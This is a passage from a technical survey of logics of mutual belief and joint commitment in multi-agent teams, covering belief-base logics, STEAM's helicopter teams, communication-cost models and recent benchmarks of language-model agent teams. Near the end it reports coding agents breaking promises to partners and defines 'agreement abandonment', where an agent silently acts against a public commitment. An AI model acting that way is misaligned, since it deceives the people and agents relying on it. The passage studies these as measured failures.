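Collective commitments are harder to fit in. In the robust grade, the group mutually believes that a particular member i has made a promise to another member j. The promise includes a mutual belief between i and j, which then sits inside the group's mutual belief, and R1 forbids this. The designer can leave out the inner belief without changing the meaning, because if the whole group mutually believes that i has the intention and j has the goal, it also mutually believes that i and j mutually believe this.

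This does not work for the strong grade, where the group mutually believes only that every part of the plan is covered by some pair. Dziubiński suggests an alternative in which the group mutually believes that, for each part, some member intends to do it and some member wants it done. Each such pair is aware of its arrangement, but the group no longer mutually believes that the pairs are aware. In the team of mathematicians, l could be sure that somebody intends to check the theorem, but not that the checker and the colleague who wants it checked know about each other.

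R1 also excludes some ordinary statements about groups. In the muddy children puzzle, when nobody answers the father's first question, the children come to mutually believe that none of them can yet tell whether they are muddy. That statement has the children's beliefs directly inside their mutual belief. The weak mutual goal of Levesque and his co-authors has the same form, since it includes mutual belief about whether each agent believes the goal has been achieved.

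Dziubiński recommends R2 for the parts of a specification that concern only beliefs or only motivation, and R1 for the parts that mix them. This seems sensible, but two parts that are each satisfiable can still contradict each other, so the designer eventually has to check them together. The NP-complete versions can still be hard in the worst case, and the degree of the polynomial that bounds the size of a model grows with both the number of agents and the depth. Dziubiński proposes translating these versions into propositional logic, for which good solvers exist. Dziubiński and colleagues also expect many of the formulas that developers write to be easier than the worst case.

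### Storing beliefs in a base

In *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, Lorini and Rapion (2022) redefine mutual belief instead of restricting where it may occur. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of formulas. Agent i explicitly believes α, written △_i α, if α is in its base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every state that fits its base and the general laws of the domain. The bases therefore determine the model's belief arrows, which no longer need to be specified separately.

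Implicit common belief is the usual mutual belief, C_G. Explicit common belief, ▽_G α, requires every member's belief base to contain both α and the formula ▽_G α itself.

▽_G α ↔ ⋀_{i∈G} (△_i α ∧ △_i ▽_G α)

Explicit common belief implies implicit common belief. If ▽_G α is true, then α and ▽_G α are true in every state that any member considers possible, so the induction rule for C_G applies with ▽_G α as χ.

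The converse does not hold, because agents can have an implicit common belief without having the explicit one. Suppose two drivers' bases each contain only "the river has flooded" and "if the river has flooded, the bridge is closed". The bridge is closed in every state that fits these bases. If the drivers have the same bases in all the states under consideration, they implicitly believe at every level that the bridge is closed. But neither base contains this conclusion, so the drivers have no explicit common belief in it.

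Satisfiability is in PSPACE for the logic with explicit common belief, but EXPTIME-hard for the logic with implicit common belief. The complexity is lower in the explicit case partly because the formula inside ▽_G can refer to what agents have stored, but not to what they implicitly believe or consider possible. The formula therefore cannot express the counter's requirement that an agent always consider some further state possible.

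Lorini and Rapion also do not require beliefs to be consistent, which matters for the PSPACE result. In their basic logic, an agent with a contradictory base considers no state possible, so the chain ends there. If every agent had to consider some state possible, as in KD45, the drivers could store the counter's rules, and an explicit common belief in those rules would force the long chain again. The PSPACE result therefore does not automatically carry over to TeamLog, whose agents have consistent beliefs.

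Lorini and Rapion illustrate their logic with two robots on opposite sides of a narrow passage. The robots collide unless both keep right or both keep left. Each is willing to obey an instruction if it explicitly believes that the instruction exists and that the other robot is willing too. If the robots have explicit common belief in this rule and in each other's willingness, and then publicly learn that they must keep right, they implicitly believe at every level that both will do so.

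When a group learns α publicly, every member first adds α to its base and then adds ▽_G α. This closely resembles Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge's two-broadcast procedure. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete when the language includes such updates. The updates can only add beliefs, so a robot that stores "the passage is clear" and later learns that it is blocked ends up with both beliefs.

The logic with lower complexity can express less. It has no operator for mutual belief at every level, so a designer can check whether a specification guarantees, for example, the fifth level of belief in p, but not whether it guarantees all levels. Explicit common belief also does not extend to consequences, so a group may have it in p and in q but not in "p and q". For real programs this is arguably an advantage, since it avoids logical omniscience at the explicit level. The language also has no goals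 or intentions, so it cannot express CI_G, which is a more serious gap for a theory of teamwork. Lorini and Rapion conjecture that a language with both kinds of common belief would remain in EXPTIME.

### Newer logics of groups

Later work has mostly axiomatised more kinds of group attitude. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) also uses belief bases, but merges the members' bases to calculate how strongly the group believes something. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (2025) defines a group's belief through the evidence available to it, and proves that the resulting logic is complete and decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) proves completeness and decidability for common knowledge in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every proposition is either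 true or false. Decidability follows because the completeness proofs build finite models.

Leaving out the fixed point still tends to keep the complexity down. *Epistemic Skills* (2025) finds that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for several logics of knowledge without common knowledge. Troquard's decidable logic of group action also has no fixed point, because a group has only finitely many possible patterns of assistance. There are three patterns for two agents but many for three, and each pattern the designer allows makes the formulas longer. None of these logics includes collective intention, so they don't change the results for TeamLog.

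Mutual belief can take a long time to compute even when a program only has to evaluate it in a given situation. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) describes a planner that works out what agents believe from what they have seen. Checking general belief, meaning that every member believes something, takes polynomial time. Checking common belief can take exponential time, because the planner has to keep combining the agents' perspectives until nothing changes. The planner makes these checks as it generates search states, so using general belief where the task allows could save time repeatedly.

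## How running systems have used the definitions

The designers of the first systems treated theories of teamwork as specifications and turned them into rules about what an agent must tell its team and when, so a program could follow a theory without testing any formula for satisfiability. Milind Tambe turned joint persistent goals into such rules in STEAM, which he published in 1997.

STEAM grew out of a military training simulator in which programs piloted helicopters. At first, programmers wrote a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. Tambe lists failures in demonstrations in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. One pilot processed its orders early and set off while its teammates were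 still at base. The programmers tried adding a plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

### Joint commitments as code

Each pilot runs plans called operators, which have rules for starting, carrying out and ending an activity. STEAM adds team operators, such as "engage the enemy", and a team forms a joint intention by selecting one. Each agent also keeps a "team state", its own record of what the team mutually believes. The agents have no shared memory, so these records can differ, and each is in effect a list of one-sided mutual beliefs.

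A team starts a team operator by a version of Smith and Cohen's exchange of requests and confirmations:

1. The leader broadcasts its commitment, and repeats the message if the team has not committed itself within a time limit.
2. The other members broadcast their own commitments in turn.
3. Once all of them have done so, the team begins.

STEAM has no procedure for negotiation, so members who disagree conform to the leader's choice.

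An agent can end a team operator only by updating the team state. Suppose a pilot on the way home sees enemy tanks ahead. The tanks make the planned route unachievable and are not recorded in the pilot's team state, so the pilot must broadcast that the team should abandon the route. The pilot also broadcasts the tanks' position and heading, because the next operator, evasion, needs them. Under the same rule, a commander cannot leave without telling the company.

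The definition of a joint persistent goal does not specify how a team should recover from a failure. STEAM handles recovery in a way that resembles SharedPlans. The designer states whether a team operator needs every member's role or only one of them, and which roles depend on others. If the lead helicopter of a formation crashes, the others infer that they cannot continue as planned and adopt a new team operator, "repair". A member that can lead and whose current role is not critical announces that it is taking over. If nobody can fill a critical role, the team gives up together. When the scout crashes, the company now goes home instead of waiting.

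Jennings had already built GRATE*, a system based on joint intentions, for managing the transport of electricity. As Tambe describes it, an organiser agent detects that a task needs joint action, recruits a team and secures its members' commitments. Jennings's theory, joint responsibility, requires agents to commit to a common recipe as well as to the goal, because they should react differently when the recipe fails than when the goal itself is lost. GRATE* seems to have been designed for about three agents, and its commitments have only these two levels. In STEAM, joint intentions can be nested to any depth, and subteams can have their own.

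### Weighing the cost of a message

Announcing the start and end of every team operator takes many messages, which can slow a team down or reveal it to an enemy. STEAM's agents therefore estimate whether each message is worthwhile. Suppose an agent learns that a team operator has ended. Let τ be the probability that its teammates do not all know this, C_mt the cost of the resulting miscoordination, C_c the cost of a message, and B the team's reward for ending the operator. The expected value of sending the message is B − C_c, and that of staying silent is B − τ·C_mt. The agent therefore sends the message if and only if:

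τ·C_mt > C_c

In good visibility, pilots do not report reaching a point on their route, because the others have probably noticed and little harm follows if they have not. They do report tanks, even though the others have probably seen those too, because a mistake could be disastrous. The designer sets the costs, and the agent estimates τ partly by assuming that nearby teammates can see whatever it sees. All the values are low, medium or high.

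Tambe points out that the theory requires agents to commit to attaining mutual belief, not to sending messages. This justifies an agent's silence when the others already know. It justifies silence less strongly when the agent finds the message too burdensome to send, since the team may then never attain the mutual belief.

STEAM ran in two helicopter simulations and in simulated robot soccer.

| Domain | Largest team | Rules per agent | Of these, STEAM rules | Team operators |
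|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (helicopters attack enemy vehicles) | 8 | 1,575 | 283 | 17 |
| Transport (escorts protect troop carriers) | 16 | 1,333 | 283 | 14 |
| RoboCup soccer | 11 | 454 | 110 | 11 |

The second helicopter team reused all the teamwork rules and added none. The soccer team used only 38% of them, because its players were poor at recognising what their teammates were doing.

To test the message rule, Tambe compared a "balanced" team that followed it with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that communicated only when miscoordination would be very harmful. With four helicopters, the balanced team completed the attack mission under six sets of conditions. The cautious team also succeeded, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six agents its simulation ran slower than real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to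 the battle position. In the transport mission, it managed with one or two messages until Tambe made the transports arrive late.

All three teams had the same joint commitments, so this comparison is evidence for selective communication but not for the definition itself. The evidence for the definition is that the pilots avoided almost all the earlier failures and earned favourable reviews from expert human pilots for their performance in about ten military exercises.

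### Replacing mutual belief with one private belief

Later teams used a simpler test for mutual belief. In *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, Nair and Tambe (2005) describe team plans whose conditions include mutual belief, such as a helicopter mission that begins when the task force mutually believes that it is at the starting point. Since infinitely many levels of nested belief are hard to realise in practice, they approximate mutual belief by an agent's private belief that all the members believe the proposition, which they describe as usual in practical systems.

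In symbols, agent i tests B_i E_G φ instead of B_i C_G φ. In a team of two agents, a and b, agent a checks that it believes φ and that b believes φ, but does not check B_a B_b B_a φ or anything deeper. If both agents' checks succeed, the team has E_G^2 φ, the second level of general belief.

The missing third level matters when one agent passes the test and the other does not. Suppose helicopters a and b must enter a valley together once they mutually believe p, "the radar in the valley is destroyed". Headquarters first tells b that p is true, then tells a the same and adds that b already knows. Helicopter b knows that headquarters meant to contact a, but not whether it succeeded.

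| World | p (radar destroyed) | a's belief arrows go to | b's belief arrows go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (actual): both have heard | true | u | u, v |
| v: only b has heard | true | w | u, v |
| w: neither has heard, radar intact | false | w | w |

At u, helicopter a believes p and believes that b believes p, so it passes the test and enters the valley. Helicopter b considers v possible, where a does not believe p, so b fails the test and stays behind.

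Every belief that a has at u is true, including its belief that b does not know whether a has heard. So a could have predicted that b would wait, but the test ignores this information. The full condition, B_a C_G p, would have stopped a, because a chain of arrows leads from u through v to w, where the radar is intact. That condition can also let an agent act alone, as in the lost-message case, but only if the agent's belief in C_G p is false, because if a's belief is true, b has the same belief and will act too.

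STEAM's exchange of commitments would prevent this accident, since agent a would have to wait for agent b's confirmation. But STEAM skips the exchange when it estimates that the expected harm from skipping it is less than the burden of sending the messages. Skipping the exchange is therefore safest for tasks in which acting alone does little damage.

### When mutual belief is worth attaining

David Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, ask how much a team gains from mutual belief. Their model assumes only that the members share one reward function. It specifies the possible states, the effects of actions, what each agent can observe, and how much each message reduces the team's reward. Mutual belief has no value of its own in this model, so a team should attain it only if that increases its expected reward.

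They consider an agent that has just learned that the team has achieved a goal. Announcing this is the best choice, for that one decision, if the expected loss from teammates' carrying on in ignorance is at least the cost of the message. Three cases follow:

- If every agent can observe the state of the world for itself, mutual belief forms without a message, so the agent should not pay for one.
- If messages are free, the agent should always send one.
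- Otherwise, it has to consider what its teammates may have seen, what they would do next with and without the message, and what the difference would cost.

The time needed for the third calculation grows exponentially with the number of future steps. STEAM's inequality is a rough substitute that uses one number for the chance of miscoordination and another for the harm it would do.

Pynadath and Tambe test these rules on two helicopters crossing enemy territory. A radar stands at one of eight positions along the way. The escort can destroy it, but the transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. The transport may see the radar destroyed, and the escort can also report it. They vary the transport's ability to observe the destruction and the penalty for sending a message, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

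The next table gives the reward lost compared with the best single decision about whether to send the message. Under Jennings's rule, an agent announces success as soon as it believes the goal has been achieved.

| Rule for the escort | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings: always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, cost of miscoordination set to low | 0.063 | 0.587 |
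| STEAM, cost of miscoordination set to medium | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting did no better on average than never reporting. It did worst when messages carried a high penalty and the transport would probably have seen the event anyway. At the extreme, the escort loses a full unit of reward by reporting an event the transport is certain to see. Never reporting did worst under the opposite conditions. STEAM follows the better of these two policies most of the time, but for any given setting it either always reports or never does. The best choice in a particular case also depends on how far the transport still has to fly, since a late report saves little time.

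In many settings where the transport might miss the event, the best policy sometimes leaves it uninformed. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that attaining mutual belief is suboptimal in these settings. This counts against an unconditional duty to report, but not against requiring reports when an agent's ignorance would greatly hurt the team's performance.

When the transport had a good view, a full search over policies found an even better one. The escort waits one step after destroying the radar, then reports only if the transport is still flying slowly. The escort thus infers what the transport believes from how it flies. The extra gain averaged only 0.011, and the search took more than 150 minutes, while finding the best single decision took under five seconds.

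The size of these losses depends on the rewards in this example. The model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and correctly and that everyone knows this, so one message always creates mutual belief. Over an unreliable channel, mutual belief would require more messages or assumptions, and the case for doing without it could be stronger.

### A robot that models its partner's beliefs

Agents may also disagree about which plans are possible. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a robot and a person preparing a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the person chooses coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this.

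An earlier system, Pike, assumed common knowledge of the feasible plans. Zhang and Williams's system, EPike, uses possible worlds, each containing a set of constraints on the plan. The robot can represent that it believes in the rule about containers and that the person does not. It can also represent beliefs about beliefs. Before each step, it simulates what might happen over the next three physical actions. It may then explain the rule, ask a question, announce an intention, or wait for the person to choose a drink. The simulation lowers the value of plans that involve talking, so the robot explains the rule only when doing so seems useful.

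Zhang and Williams tested the system with pairs of EPike programs, not with people, on tasks that included making breakfast, word puzzles, and search and rescue. On randomly generated tasks, EPike always failed less often than a version of Pike that wrongly assumed its partner shared its beliefs, and it succeeded more often if it had enough time to search. When it did not succeed, it had usually run out of time to find a good action. The search took longer the more the agents' beliefs differed.

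EPike implements nested individual belief. After a task succeeds or fails, it stops informing its partner once it believes that everyone believes the outcome, the same test that Nair and Tambe's shortcut uses. An announced intention restricts the remaining plans, but EPike has no equivalent of a joint commitment, which requires an agent to report before giving up.

### Teams of language models

Recent teams often consist of language models, which can coordinate in ordinary English. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), their shared intent typically comes from a common system prompt, the standing instructions that each model receives. At most, such a prompt makes each agent intend the same thing. Mutual belief would also require the agents to assume that the others have received and accepted the same instructions.

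*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when such agents have to organise themselves. In each of 652 tasks, two coding agents add different features to the same software, working on separate copies but able to send each other messages. The features are compatible, but usually affect overlapping code. Teams based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced direct conflicts between edits, but did not significantly increase success. In one case, the agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

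The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for instance by leaving a question unanswered. So the study measures whether agents use correct beliefs about each other's actions and keep their promises. It does not test mutual belief, though successful teams that divided the work explicitly confirmed the division to each other.

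*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) defines a kind of broken promise in negotiations, "agreement abandonment", in which an agent makes a public commitment specific enough for its partner to rely on, then acts against it without warning the partner, retracting the commitment or renegotiating it. A joint persistent goal rules out a similar silent withdrawal, and also permits withdrawal only for certain reasons.

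Coordination is still not automatic in models newer than the two in the *CooperBench* result, which are now more than a year old. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of coding agents, some using Claude Opus 4.8, a protocol that replaces free messages with structured records. An agent building one module records how other modules may use it. The software that runs the agents checks the finished code against this record and rejects provable mismatches. If the record changes, every agent that depends on it must read the new version before finishing. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the protocol raised the test pass rate by 28.2% compared with teams using free messages, and by 10.6% compared with a single agent. By these averages, teams using free messages did worse than an agent working alone.

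*AECP* moves part of the duty to report from the agents to the software around them. An agent that changes an agreement does not need to remember whom to tell, because the procedure makes sure that every affected agent has read the change. The result is closer to general belief than to mutual belief. The agents could get closer to mutual belief if they all knew that the software enforces this rule, but the protocol does not depend on that.

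Other systems make promises explicit. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM, but implements something closer to social commitment. Two agents in Minecraft each have private information about a task. One proposes a sequence of actions for itself and a continuation for its partner, such as "I deliver the planks, you make the crafting table". If their plans are compatible, the first agent is committed to delivering the planks, and the second is committed to making the table once it has received them. The program verifies both steps in the game.

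Zhu and colleagues define these commitments as obligations tied to observable events. They don't need to represent an intention, a goal or mutual belief in both, which together make up social commitment in TeamLog. They also check separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether the task succeeded, since agents can keep their commitments and still fail if they divided the work wrongly. With small models running locally, the compact proposals reduced the median time to form a commitment by 68.2% compared with free-form messages, with the same success rate. Commitments covering several steps raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

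*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, which implements nested belief more directly. Its agents store beliefs of the forms B_i φ and B_i B_j φ. If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes it is there. She then predicts what Bob will do, and sends a message if their plans seem likely to conflict or one of them lacks something the other knows. In two simulated household environments, this method reduced communication by 64–79% and improved efficiency by 4–28% compared with the strongest alternative. With GPT-4o, for example, the agents delivered 85% of the objects in a transport task, against 81% for the next best system. Nair and Tambe's shortcut uses the same two levels of belief, so the helicopter accident could happen to these agents too.

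In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), language models tried to give characters particular beliefs by sending them to different rooms, where they would see different things. The most recent models completed many of these tasks, but did worse when there were more beliefs or the beliefs were more deeply nested.

A team may also fail because its members never combine their information. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, tested simulated robots that each had a different camera view and private facts. In one task, three robots decide whether to serve a sandwich. One knows that fruit with black dots is spoiled, but only another can see the tomato, which has black dots. In free discussion, the first robot never mentions the rule, and the team votes to serve the sandwich.

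With free discussion, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stayed near chance in one household setting. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved the household tasks but still struggled in a more complex hospital setting. A protocol called HUDDLE, in which the robots share private facts, check visual claims and assess the evidence before voting, raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. The study measures something like Roy and Schwenkenbecher's pooled knowledge, in that the robots' combined information implies the right answer but no robot knows it at first.

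*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) follows Pynadath and Tambe in comparing agents with a calculated optimum. It uses tasks with known correct probabilities to determine when agents can make an accurate joint prediction by exchanging only their probability estimates, and when this loses information they need. This separates a poor choice of what to communicate from mistakes in carrying out that choice.

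None of these teams of language models implements a joint persistent goal, a SharedPlan or a collective intention in full, and none of the studies measures mutual belief at every level. One proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing for mutual belief. Agents would find out the colour of a key and open a lock. Some would talk freely, some would have to state their own beliefs, and others would also have to state what their partners believe and acknowledge what they know their partners know. The proposal predicts at least 90% agreement in the last group, but reports no results. Even that much agreement would not establish mutual belief, because agents can agree about the key and about each other's beliefs without having the deeper levels of belief that mutual belief requires.
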